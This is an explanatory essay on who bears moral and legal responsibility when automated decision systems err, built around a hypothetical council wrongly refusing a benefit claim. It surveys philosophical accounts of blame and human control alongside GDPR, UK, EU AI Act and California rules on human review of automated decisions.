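Suppose the council's software flags a claimant because an employment record seems to show that she has a job. The record belongs to another woman with the same name and date of birth. A letter in the claimant's file gives her National Insurance number, which differs from the one on the employment record. The officer has four minutes for the claim, does not open the letter and refuses the benefit. The claimant was entitled to the money, and without it she falls behind with her rent.

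### Control and knowledge

Most theorists accept at least two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*. The control condition requires a person to have the right sort of control over what they do, which someone acting under force or coercion lacks. The epistemic condition requires them to know certain things, such as what they are doing and the moral reasons for or against it.

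The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on the treadmill, and she falls and breaks an arm. John may have had full control over pressing the button, but whether he is to blame also depends on what he knew about it. Ignorance is a much better excuse when it is not the person's own fault. If John had ignored a warning sign beside the button, not knowing what it did would be a weak excuse.

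Three other parties contributed to the decision to refuse the claimant. A programmer at the council set the software to match people by name and date of birth, because many records had no National Insurance number. The fraud manager set the four-minute limit, and kept it even though most claimants who appealed were winning. The supplier had heard from two other councils about mistaken matches but did not tell this one.

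| | Control over the refusal | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | Could have paid the claim | Did not know the match was wrong, but had the letter in the file |
| Programmer | Could have chosen a stricter matching rule | Knew the rule could confuse two people, but never tested how often |
| Fraud manager | Could have allowed more time for each claim | Knew that most appeals succeeded, but did not ask why |
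| Supplier | Could have warned the council | Knew about mistaken matches elsewhere, but not about this claimant |

None of them knew that this claimant was honest, but each could have made the refusal less likely, and each either knew of a danger or could easily have discovered it. The supplier has the weakest excuse, because a warning would have taken almost no effort. The officer was careless not to open the letter if the file contained three documents, but if it contained 60, the fraud manager had made it likely that somebody would miss the letter. A target for refusals would also reduce the officer's blame, but wouldn't remove it, because the pressure of a target is much weaker than force.

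### When many people contribute

The council might reply that so many people played a part that it would be unfair to blame any of them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in a 1980 article, called this difficulty the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) was writing about government officials, but the argument applies to any large organisation:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only insofar as they caused it, and did not act under compulsion or in ignorance.
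2. In a large organisation, many people each contribute a little, often without knowing what the others are doing.
3. No single contribution is therefore in proportion to the harm.
4. So no individual is responsible for the harm.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, replies that investigators can often get further by describing the outcome more precisely. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage from a massive oil spill, but investigators have a better chance of finding out who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, nobody at the council single-handedly caused "the failure of the benefits service", but one programmer did leave a matching rule untested. Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. Executives can be responsible even if they did not foresee that a particular team would skip a particular step, because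 some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them.

Another weakness in the third step of the argument is its assumption that each person is less to blame when more people are involved. If the officer could have prevented the refusal by opening a letter, the supplier's silence does not make the officer any less careless.

Thompson rejects two easier solutions. A leader who "takes responsibility" for everything usually suffers few consequences, and people often then stop looking for anyone else who was responsible. Blaming only the organisation makes its members either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did. He does not object to making the organisation pay compensation as well.

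Thompson's main example of a missed opportunity is the commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission chose not to blame individuals, and its report instead described general faults such as a "failure of imagination". He argues that reformers could not tell from the report which posts to redesign, because they did not know who had failed to share information or what else those people could have done.

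He concedes that a disaster may still be out of proportion to all the individual faults combined. He therefore wants organisations to appoint named overseers to watch for defects in how the work is arranged and get them corrected. The council could have one official count mistaken matches every month. If the mistakes continued, everyone would know whose job it had been to notice them, though that would not settle who is to blame for the claimant's rent arrears.

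Computing makes it harder to identify who is responsible for harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts four barriers that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996: the problem of many hands, bugs that developers can describe as unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies owning software without being liable for it. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. So many programmers, executives and others had worked on it that the responsibility of the key individuals was hard to see.

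### Systems that learn

Many hands make responsible people hard to find. According to Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), there are some machines for which no such person exists. He argues as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, which gives the operator control. The operator is then responsible if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer if it does not.
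3. A learning machine can change its own rules while it is in use, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible.

For the second step, Matthias gives the example of a candle. If someone uses a candle normally and burns their house down, they are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. For the third, he imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making the executive miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall on average, but could not have predicted this wait. Since such machines learn by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility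 gap.

The last step is doubtful, because a manufacturer who cannot predict a particular mistake may still know that mistakes of that kind will happen. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point, though it may be the one that matters most to someone harmed by the machine. *In the loop, out of sync*, a paper for a conference in Utrecht in June 2026, cites Köhler and colleagues, who argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. Other philosophers insist that the outputs of learning systems are in principle unpredictable, and that blame is unjust unless somebody has suitably constrained the system.

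The appeal to negligence works well against the council because its matching rule doesn't change and the programmer could have tested it on 200 old claims. It would work less well if the software retrained itself every night on the officer's latest refusals, because yesterday's test might not apply today. But the claimant could then blame whoever chose to let it retrain without further tests.

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap, because moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that there are gaps but welcomes some of them. In a tragic choice, such as deciding which of two patients gets the last hospital bed, every option wrongs somebody, and it may be a relief if nobody has to bear the blame. That defence would not help the council,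 because the claimant's case was not a tragic choice and the right decision was to pay her.

Oimann and Tollon (2024) think that people in this debate often misunderstand one another because they do not state their assumptions about what responsibility is. On one view, responsibility is a fact about a person's control and knowledge, so a new machine could leave nobody who meets the conditions for it. On another, it depends on how people hold one another to account, and they can change those practices when the machines change. Matthias's argument relies on something like the first view, while Tigard's is closer to the second.

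Some duties do not depend on settling this. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze compares the people who develop and use a system with the parents of a child who has broken something. We may not blame the parents as if they had broken it themselves, but we expect them to apologise, explain and put things right. Goetze calls this "moral entanglement". On this view, the council and its supplier would have to explain the refusal, apologise for it and correct the fault, and if nobody could explain how the software decides, they should replace it. The claimant probably wants these things more than she wants someone to blame. The comparison fits the council better than it fits a junior programmer who left two years ago, and Goetze accepts that the theory needs more detail.

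### Whether the software can be responsible

Goetze reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation warning that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Most of the writers discussed here agree with the first claim. Goetze is confident that no existing computer system has the capacities that moral responsibility requires.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* that role and causal responsibility are not enough for moral responsibility. The agent must also be capable of being responsible, which includes having access to the relevant information. Other people can then properly demand that the agent justify what it did. If an autopilot steers a ship to safety, the passengers may be impressed or happy, but it would be odd for them to respect the autopilot, or to resent it after a wreck.

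One of Goetze's supporting arguments is out of date. Goetze wrote that a loan applicant probably cannot ask a computer for its reasons, but language models can now produce long answers to such questions. Even so, producing an explanation does not mean a program has a duty to give the applicant one, and an applicant who receives a false explanation still needs a person to complain about.

Opinions differ on whether only humans can be morally responsible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, argue that responsibility arises in the relations between people and machines, and that nobody can assign it to separate actors, "whether human or digital". They describe a boy who washes his hands compulsively and is offered a wristband that detects stress. His therapists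 would rely on his parents, on technicians, and on sensor data that they understand poorly and can hardly control.

This view spreads responsibility out instead of placing it on the wristband, so it gives little support to the idea that a machine alone can be blamed. It describes how the boy's treatment works well, but it does not give the claimant a satisfactory answer, because she cannot demand an explanation from a set of relations. Kropp and Renner do say that accountability, which they distinguish from responsibility, lies with whoever must answer for the consequences.

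### Operators who absorb the blame

In practice, the blame often goes to whoever was nearest to the failure. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person who absorbs the blame protects the reputation of the technology.

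One of her examples is Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, workers trying to fix a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that the reactor had too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

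Newspapers reported that human error was mainly to blame for the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. People generally took "human failures" to mean the operators' failures. But humans had also designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the same pipe. Elish argues that many people share control over such a system, while the public sees only the last people to operate it.

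Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse. She argues that they received more blame than their control justified, though they may still have deserved some. Applying her argument to a new case requires first working out who controlled what. Her evidence consists of a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it cannot establish how often operators are blamed too much.

In the Therac-25 accidents, by contrast, investigators found the manufacturer at fault. Technicians had repeated treatments because the machine's screen wrongly showed that a patient had received no dose. The first public reports came almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already reached that finding. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. But they can also form without much publicity, as when the Post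 Office blamed sub-postmasters for Horizon's false shortfalls for years before most people had heard of the case.

### Organisations that hide behind a system

An operator may become a crumple zone without anyone planning it. Rubel and colleagues describe something more active, which they call agency laundering. They compare it to money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of an honest business. In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but would rather not face its supporters, so the head appoints a committee of people who are certain to abolish it and then tells the supporters that the committee decided.

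An organisation launders its agency if it meets five conditions:

1. It is morally responsible for some area, such as deciding benefit claims.
2. It gives something else, such as a program or a committee, a part in causing what happens there.
3. It ascribes morally relevant qualities to that thing, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the results itself.
5. As a result, it fails to give an adequate account of events for which it is responsible.

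Suppose the council's letter tells the claimant that "an independent data check" found her to be in work. The phrase makes the check sound neutral and reliable, and hides the council's choice of a matching rule that can mistake one person for another. The claimant will probably dispute the data instead of asking why the council chose the rule. If the letter had explained how the council matches records and admitted that this sometimes goes wrong, the refusal would have been just as mistaken, but the council would not have laundered its agency.

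When deciding which teachers to dismiss, Houston's school district used software called EVAAS, which scored teachers from their students' test results. The district defended it as a reliable measure of students' progress. But the American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such test scores. The district therefore used scores that mostly reflected other influences to tell teachers they were ineffective. Rubel and colleagues consider this agency laundering.

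In the other case, a Wisconsin judge mentioned a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing a man named Loomis. The state's Supreme Court accepted this because the judge had also given independent reasons, but it prohibited courts from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues think the ruling prevents laundering, because the judge still has to justify the sentence. They acknowledge that a judge might unconsciously find reasons to fit the score. A duty to give reasons cannot prevent this, either for a judge or for an officer who writes a justification after seeing a flag.

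Rubel and colleagues argue that "laundering" is a separate wrong, not just a colourful name for dishonesty. An organisation that launders its agency wrongs people by making it harder for them to ask for its reasons, even if its decision was defensible. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether an organisation can do this by accident. They also warn that a manufacturer may launder its agency by claiming that there is a responsibility gap.

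An organisation can deflect responsibility onto people as well as software. If the council announces that "a trained officer reviewed your claim", it implies that the officer used care and judgement, although it limited the review to four minutes. The claimant will then question the officer, who cannot change the time limit or the matching rule.

### Meaningful human control

To prevent this, an organisation needs to know before any harm occurs that its people really control the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two necessary conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They were writing mainly about weapons, where campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" without defining it exactly. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may lack the information or the options to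 affect the outcome. They also argue that someone can control a system without being close to the action, by setting the right limits in advance.

The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but researchers discovered that it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classed a husky in the snow as a wolf. Checking for tracking therefore requires asking what the system would do if the facts were different, as well as whether its answers so far have been right.

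The council wants to pay people who are entitled to benefits. The software would have flagged the claimant if she had had a job, but it also flagged her without one, because it was responding to the other woman's job. The officer could have corrected this only by opening the letter. The arrangement therefore does not track the council's reasons for people who share a name and date of birth with someone else, though it may do so for nearly everyone else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a sufficient response to the relevant reasons, not a perfect one, and they let the threshold depend on the context. Somebody at the council would have to make a moral judgement about how many mistaken matches are tolerable.

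The council could also improve tracking without changing the algorithm. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under control if it drives in a separate lane. Similarly, the council could run the match only on records that include a National Insurance number and leave the others to its officers.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases in which responsibility traces back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

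Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail even when everybody means well. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same problem arises at the council if the programmer knows that the matching rule can mistake one person for another but expects the officer to catch the mistakes, and the officer accepts responsibility for the decision but believes that the software compares National Insurance numbers. One of them understands the software and the other accepts responsibility, but nobody does both. A short conversation between the programmer and the officer could fix this.

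Operators also have a duty to check, before relying on a system, whether it will allow them to do what they ought to do, as a pilot should before a flight. Designers should not make such checks unduly difficult. An officer who asks how the software matches people and gets no answer has a much better excuse than one who never asks.

A system can meet both conditions and still be bad. If the council's managers wanted to refuse as many claims as they could get away with, software that helped them do so might track their reasons very well, and they would understand what they were doing. Tracing would then make it easier to blame them.

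### Whom people blame

The two experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* tested whether ordinary people's judgements follow these distinctions. The 780 participants read about Astra, an AI system that decides how urgently hospital patients need care. Astra misclassifies a patient, who dies a preventable death. Participants rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

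In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse either had to authorise Astra's decisions (in the loop), only had to intervene when necessary (on the loop), or was out of the loop. Ratings of the nurse were very similar in the first two versions, and both differed from the out-of-the-loop ratings by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect. The corresponding differences for the IT staff and the board were more than 0.73 standard deviations. Astra's rating was effectively the same in all three versions. These participants largely ignored the difference between being in the loop and being on it, which policymakers and scholars pay a great deal of attention to.

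The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the arrangement met the tracking and tracing conditions. This made no detectable difference to ratings of Astra or the nurse, but it did affect ratings of the IT staff and the board. *In the loop, out of sync* concludes that design failures shift blame up the chain of decisions. The effect was reliable but modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board after allowing for the experiment's other factors.

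The finding about the nurse fits Elish's argument. When the design was at fault, participants assigned responsibility differently to the people behind it but still held the nurse responsible. However, both experiments used the same kind of hospital story, and people may judge a refused benefit differently from a death.

Surveys of this kind can show whom people blame, but not whether they are right. Rubel and colleagues agree with the philosopher Marina Oshana that people are suitable targets for blame because they are responsible, and that being blamed does not make them responsible. Participants in the drone experiment misjudged even their own control, so people can presumably misjudge a nurse's.

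*In the loop, out of sync* still gives a good reason to take public opinion seriously. People may see rules that assign responsibility in unexpected ways as arbitrary or unfair, and stop complying with them. But a council that simply followed public opinion could punish its officer for faults in the design. It could instead tell people more about how it makes decisions. The participants in these experiments at least knew that Astra had designers and a board. A claimant whose refusal letter names only the officer has no reason to blame anyone else, unless the council also tells her about the matching rule, the four minutes and the warning the supplier never gave.

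## When does the law count a decision as human, and who is liable?

A decision may not legally count as human even if the refusal letter names an officer. Data protection law treats decisions by people and by machines differently, so a claimant's rights can depend on what the officer did in those four minutes. Other rules determine who has to compensate her.

### Rubber stamps

In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner (2019) uses the term quasi-automation for a process that is automated in practice but includes a person as a rubber stamp. If the council's software refused every flagged claim by itself, the council would have to follow the rules on automated decisions. If the council then paid someone to click "confirm" 100 times each morning, those rules might no longer apply, although every claimant would get the same result. Wagner calls this pattern binary liability, because the law aims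 to regulate either the human or the machine when the decision comes from both.

Two of Wagner's examples show how little the person may be able to do. The driver of a partly self-driving car needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too slow to prevent many crashes. Wagner suggests the driver is there partly so that somebody will be liable. Border guards in the EU have on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. When software that analyses passenger records names someone as a possible criminal, officers are free to ignore it, but Wagner thinks they very rarely do. He bases this on conversations with people who know the field rather than on a count of cases.

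The size of the gap this leaves in the law depends on how much a person must do before a decision counts as human. If a click is enough, any organisation can easily avoid the rules.

### The European rule

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

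Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

A committee of European data protection regulators said in its 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". It also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation has to comply even if nobody objects. The European Commission later tried to change this reading of Article 22, according to Rijo.

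An officer who approves everything unread does not remove a decision from the scope of Article 22, so Wagner's gap is narrower than it first appears. But someone has to prove that the officer approved decisions without reading them, and the organisation holds most of the evidence.

### When a score is already the decision

In Germany, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but kept the weights of the factors secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

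The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA, which had one, would not have been obliged to give it, and the lender would have been unable to.

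The ruling matters for any supplier that sends scores to its customers. If a firm calculated fraud scores for a council in the EU, and the council refused nearly everyone with a high score, the firm might be making automated decisions about people it had never dealt with. The Court set no figure for how strongly a customer must rely on the score, and an override rate alone could not show whether the reliance was strong enough.

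A later ruling, in case C-203/22 of February 2025, made it harder for organisations to keep their decision procedures secret. Rijo reports that they must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they believe the explanation would reveal a trade secret, they must take that claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer.

### Proving that someone reviewed the case

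In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide what counted as a token review in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber instructed these employees in its internal protocols to consider other facts as well as the software's results.

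Two people had nominally reviewed the decisions, but Uber did not explain to the court how they had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Eurofound, an EU agency, also records in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* that the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a human in the loop.

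The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and he did not dispute this, so the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. The court did not require proof that the interview led to a better decision.

Uber lacked evidence, and the council could easily have the same problem. A policy requiring officers to read the whole file does not prove that they did. A note of a telephone call to the claimant would be much better evidence, and the officer might also have learned from the call that she had no job.

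The Dutch Data Protection Authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for making decisions about drivers without any human review. Uber had automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or who had low ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of EU regulators, adds that Uber had told drivers too little about the process. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) dates the announcement to 21 August. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, so the fine is not final.

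The Amsterdam court also held that the GDPR's right to information about how an algorithm works covers only fully automated decisions, so a claimant can lose that right when a person takes part. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on this and two related rulings, Metikoš (2023) criticises that reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person makes. He points out that the Austrian regulator granted a request for such information in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. He concedes that the text of the GDPR is unclear enough to support either view.

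### Decisions made in stages

Lawyers often look for a human at the last step of a decision. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) argue that this can miss earlier steps, because many systems sort people before a human considers their cases.

They warn that a process can look adequately supervised as a whole but be fully automated for some people, such as job candidates whose "red" scores a recruiting manager barely examines. An early automated step can also rule out outcomes that a person might later have chosen.

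They raise two further difficulties, both of which affect the council. The first is whether the decision is the flag, which determines who comes under suspicion, or the officer's refusal. The second is whether to judge an early step by its possible effects or its actual ones. A flag that the officer clears within minutes hardly affects the claimant, while the same flag can cost another person a month's rent. If only actual effects count, the council cannot know whether the flag was a significant decision until the officer has finished.

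The SCHUFA ruling resolved part of this two years later, when the court accepted that an earlier step can be the decision. But the ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so a council that produces and uses its own flags might argue that its case is different.

### The new British rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Organisations may now automate significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use special category data, such as information about health. If the council's software used medical details from disability claims, the council would need one of a few specific grounds for automating the decision, such as legal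 authorisation combined with a substantial public interest.

The new Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The regulator interprets this phrase in its draft guidance of 31 March, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which lists five things that the person involved should do or have. The table applies them to the officer who refused the claimant with the common name, assuming the officer believed the software compared National Insurance numbers.

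| What the draft expects of the person | The officer who refused the claim |
|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Saw the claim before refusing it, but for four minutes at most |
| Is able to influence the outcome | Could have paid the claim |
| Has discretion and authority to change the decision | Had both, though a target for refusals could weaken them in practice |
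| Has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Did not know that it matched people by name and date of birth |
| Takes account of the relevant data and factors | Did not open the letter that showed the mistake |

The officer fails the last two criteria and arguably the first. The draft does not specify how many criteria a decision may fail, and it describes the list as non-exhaustive. But under the draft, people should apply the criteria every time they decide about someone, so the council would find it hard to argue that this refusal had meaningful human involvement.

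The officer's carelessness would improve the claimant's position if it made the refusal count as solely automated, because she would then have a right to human intervention under the UK GDPR. If the officer had read every page and still refused her, she would have to rely on her ordinary right to appeal against a benefit decision.

Under the draft, occasional spot checks don't count as human involvement either, because the decisions nobody checks remain automated. If the council's officer looked at a random 50 of the 900 unflagged claims before payment, the other 850 would still be automated decisions. They would also be significant decisions, because the ICO treats approving a benefit as a legal effect, just like refusing it. Most of those 850 people will have no complaint, but anyone the software paid too little should be able to have a person look at their claim.

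The person must also be involved before the decision takes effect, while they can still change it. Designing or building the system does not count, because that happens long before any individual's case is decided. Typing in the data does not count either. So although the council's programmer and fraud manager had a great deal of influence over who was refused, that influence does not make a refusal a human decision in law.

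One part of the draft may exclude the kind of system that caused the worst scandals. Under it, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates personal information, not if it merely applies a rule a human has already set, as a shop's till does when it rejects certain payment cards. Australia's Robodebt software applied a simple averaging rule that officials had chosen. A public body could try to argue that such software decides nothing, although the draft elsewhere lists benefits and tax liabilities among decisions with legal effects. It would help to state more clearly that applying rules to people's records can also produce automated decisions.

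The regulator's publications suggest that the guidance is not yet final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated 13 November, still describes its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". It also mentions a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, and Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that the regulator was collecting evidence about AI agents for that code. On 30 September the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The council must follow Articles 22A to 22D now, but the five criteria are only a good indication of how the regulator is likely to apply them.

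Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, subject to Parliament's approval. Parallel rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018* apply to the police and other law enforcement bodies. These rules cover only decisions with adverse effects. They allow an organisation to withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if it soon reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement.

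Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger rules. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) summarises the committee's report of 14 September, which found that the mere presence of a human in the loop is not enough. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), written by a government scientific adviser in a personal capacity, explains that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system has not simply shaped. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The council's officer had permission but could hardly use it with only four minutes for each claim.

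### A duty to ask about the tool

Public bodies in Britain have duties that apply whether or not a decision counts as automated. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that one of these duties should require officials to check whether a tool is suitable and reliable before they depend on it.

The duty comes from a dispute about schools in the 1970s. A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, wanted to keep its grammar schools, which choose pupils by ability. The education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them, because he doubted that it could select pupils in time when teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers. In the House of Lords, then the highest court, Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question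 and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. He concluded that the education secretary had not informed himself adequately.

Later cases made this duty fairly undemanding. How far to inquire is mainly for the public authority to decide. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether that standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the standard can stay the same. If an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the tool's reliability may become so central that deciding without it is irrational.

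The argument would be strong against the council because its fraud manager knew that most claimants who appealed were winning, but did not ask why. Without such a warning, the argument would be weaker, since a council could say that it reasonably trusted a supplier's test results. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies the same duty to councils and warns that a council may struggle to justify a decision if it cannot explain where its key data came from or how good that data is.

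Public bodies must also avoid giving away powers that the law has entrusted to them. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* notes that if a computer appears to have taken a decision, a court might regard this as unlawful delegation. Rubber-stamping a computer's output could therefore be unlawful under public law even if it satisfied data protection law. However, the court usually just cancels the decision and the council has to take it again, so the claimant may wait months and then receive a properly considered refusal.

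### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Most of the rules so far apply to whoever makes the decision. The EU's AI Act also imposes duties on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act calls the organisation that uses the system the deployer. Both have duties if the system is "high-risk", a category that includes many systems for choosing job candidates, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

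Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, keep its logs, and tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

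If the claimant lived in the EU, the supplier would have to ensure that an officer could find out how the software matched people, and the council would have to choose an officer who could use that information. Neither could fully avoid responsibility by blaming the other. The division is less clear if the council changes the system, because a council that modifies it substantially can take on the duties of a provider. It would therefore be important that the council's own programmer had set the matching rule.

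The Act also gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. Under Article 86, a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a high-risk system can, for most types of system, ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This fills much of the gap that Metikoš identified in 2023, when the draft Act contained no such right.

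But the EU has postponed these duties for most of the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, people in the EU rely mainly on the GDPR. The Act also covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, which generally excludes software that just follows rules written by people. If the council's flags came entirely from a hand-written matching rule, the Act might not apply to them.

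Such laws assume that a competent person with authority will usually notice when something is wrong. Crick cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight. Green argued that many of these policies require people to do things that research suggests people cannot do reliably, and that the policies can give false reassurance about a flawed system.

### California's approach

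California's privacy regulator has made rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, and Rijo reports that the duties apply from 1 January 2027. Under them, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is similar to the one in the British draft, but shorter.

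In September 2026 the state also enacted SB 947, which concerns employers' use of automated systems in decisions such as disciplining and dismissing workers. Its predecessor, SB 7, which the governor vetoed in October 2025, would have barred employers from relying solely on software for these decisions. If an employer relied on it "primarily", a person would have had to review the output and look for other evidence, such as personnel files or colleagues' assessments. This second rule would have addressed quasi-automation, because it applied to decisions that a person had formally made.

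### When suppliers are liable

A breach of these duties can lead to a fine or an order to change the system, but the affected person does not necessarily receive compensation. To get it, they need a legal claim against a specific person or organisation.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may help an injured person claim against a software supplier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and states that software is a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

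The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Lost income alone does not count, and neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy. Someone who lost a benefit because of faulty software could not use the directive to recover the money, but might have a claim if they developed diagnosed depression as a result. The directive therefore suits claims about a defective surgical robot much better than claims about a defective fraud flag. It also does not apply to councils in England.

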